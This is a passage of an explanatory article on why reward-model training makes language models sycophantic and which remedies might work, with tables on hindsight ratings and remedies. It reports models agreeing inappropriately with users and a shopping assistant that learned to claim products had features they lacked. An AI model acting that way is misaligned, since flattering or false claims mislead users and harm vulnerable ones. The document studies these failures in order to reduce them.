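### The risk of giving lonely users more validation

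With separate reward models, a developer could also train a separate assistant for each group. This would respect differences in taste but could greatly magnify them. In the worked example, the two groups of raters differed by only 10 percentage points. If a starting model that validates 5 per cent of the time were trained with $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal model would validate 96 per cent of the time when trained on the lonely raters and 28 per cent of the time when trained on the others.

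Personalisation can have a similar effect without any retraining. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in most of the models it tested, and suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Personal conversation without a profile raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation came from a different invented user.

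Even with no profile or earlier conversation, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it. If loneliness makes people wary of criticism, lonely users may get less correction even from models that haven't been tailored to them. The researchers suggest that assistants should summarise profiles differently, or leave them out, when a user needs correcting.

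Some tailoring could still be worthwhile. A lonely user might accept a gentle correction more readily, and an assistant could adapt its tone without changing its verdict. The warmth-training experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggests that tone and verdict are hard to separate in training, so the developer would have to measure agreement with the user as well as warmth after each change.

### Asking raters about the advice

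If the problem is that everybody likes validation, changing the question may help more than changing the raters. A developer could ask raters which answer gives the user better advice and, separately, which would feel better to receive, instead of asking which is more helpful. The reward model would learn two scores, and the developer could decide how much each should count.

Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters can partly separate good advice from comfort, but those by Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval also influences judgments of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that definitions don't remove ambiguity, because raters interpret the definitions differently too. A few worked examples of kind answers that give poor advice might help more than a longer definition.

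The wording of an AI judge's instructions has a measurable but modest effect. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, promoting values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by 2 points compared with neutral instructions, while promoting the opposite values lowered it by only 1 point. Telling a judge to be less supportive may therefore reduce warmth more than it improves honesty. The experiment did not include a rubric that asked for both support and correction.

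### Ratings after the consequences are known

A rater who sees only the answer has to guess whether the advice will work, and an answer can make that guess too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this problem by collecting ratings with hindsight. An AI shopping assistant advised a simulated customer, the customer chose a product, and a simulation revealed whether the product had the feature the customer needed. An AI judge, standing in for a human rater, compared the conversations only after that.

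The researchers trained one model on these hindsight judgments and another on immediate ones, then had 200 people shop with one or the other:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

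Customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which was better. The model trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The model trained with hindsight was also slightly less sycophantic on a standard test it had not trained for, scoring 0.667 against the other model's 0.700 (lower is better).

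Shopping is a favourable case, because it is easier to check whether a television has the right resolution than whether a user should have apologised to a friend. A simulated friend's reaction would be a language model's prediction of how friends react. If that model has itself learned to favour validation, its simulated outcomes could make flattering advice look successful. Liang and colleagues did not test emotional or personal advice.

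Following up with raters later would make the simulation unnecessary. In the French experiment, people enjoyed their chatbot conversations but became lonelier by comparison, so asking them about loneliness a month later would have given the developer a different signal from the immediate ratings. Later ratings would also account for friendly models becoming less appealing over repeated sessions.

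Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone sending mixed romantic signals. Telling the user that the other person is probably busy may be reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating a single answer will not reveal that effect.

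They describe three kinds of training signal, in rising order of cost. The first scores each answer for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as supporting users without endorsing everything they believe. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, such as how much users regret a decision.

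Critics might object that follow-ups invade privacy and that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should opt in, know what the mode aims for, and be able to overrule its advice. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Requiring users to opt in also limits the remedy, because those who most want validation may be the least likely to choose an assistant that challenges them. Those who choose it may not answer a survey weeks later, and if lonely people answer less often, the developer would have to reweight the follow-up responses too.

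### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies address different causes, so a developer should find out why its model validates too much before choosing one.

| Cause | Remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely raters make too many of the comparisons | Equal say for each rater, then weights based on loneliness | Few developers have loneliness scores |
| Raters of every kind prefer validation | Separate questions about advice and comfort, or ratings after the outcome | Nobody has tested hindsight training on personal advice |
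| Raters choose answers that agree with false claims | The penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues, or balancing the data by whether the user's claim is valid | Someone has to decide which claims are false |
| Raters interpret "helpful" as "comforting" | Clearer questions, and interviews to check how raters understand them | Definitions are ambiguous too |
| Strain during rating work changes raters' choices | Psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing material | Nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings |
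| Most raters choose answers too brisk for lonely users | A rule that protects the worst-off group | It depends on how the developer compares the groups' rewards |

The remedy for strain is better working conditions, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue affect the quality of the data as well as the welfare of the workers. Improving conditions would be worthwhile even if strain did not cause bias. Reweighting would be a poor response to strain, because the same person may judge differently before and after a hard shift.

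Retraining a reward model on pairs that differ only in flattery can help if the model scores flattery higher than people do, but in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues it made the mismatch with human preferences worse. Replacing the raters may also fail if some of the comparisons come from AI judges that reproduce the earlier raters' bias.

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons set aside before training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that if those comparisons come from the same raters, the test cannot reveal a bias that the raters share. It could even make a successful correction look like a failure. In the worked example, the unweighted model predicts 59 per cent, which matches the rate in the test data, while the reweighted model predicts 57 per cent. A fair test needs comparisons from people outside the pool, chosen to match the target population.
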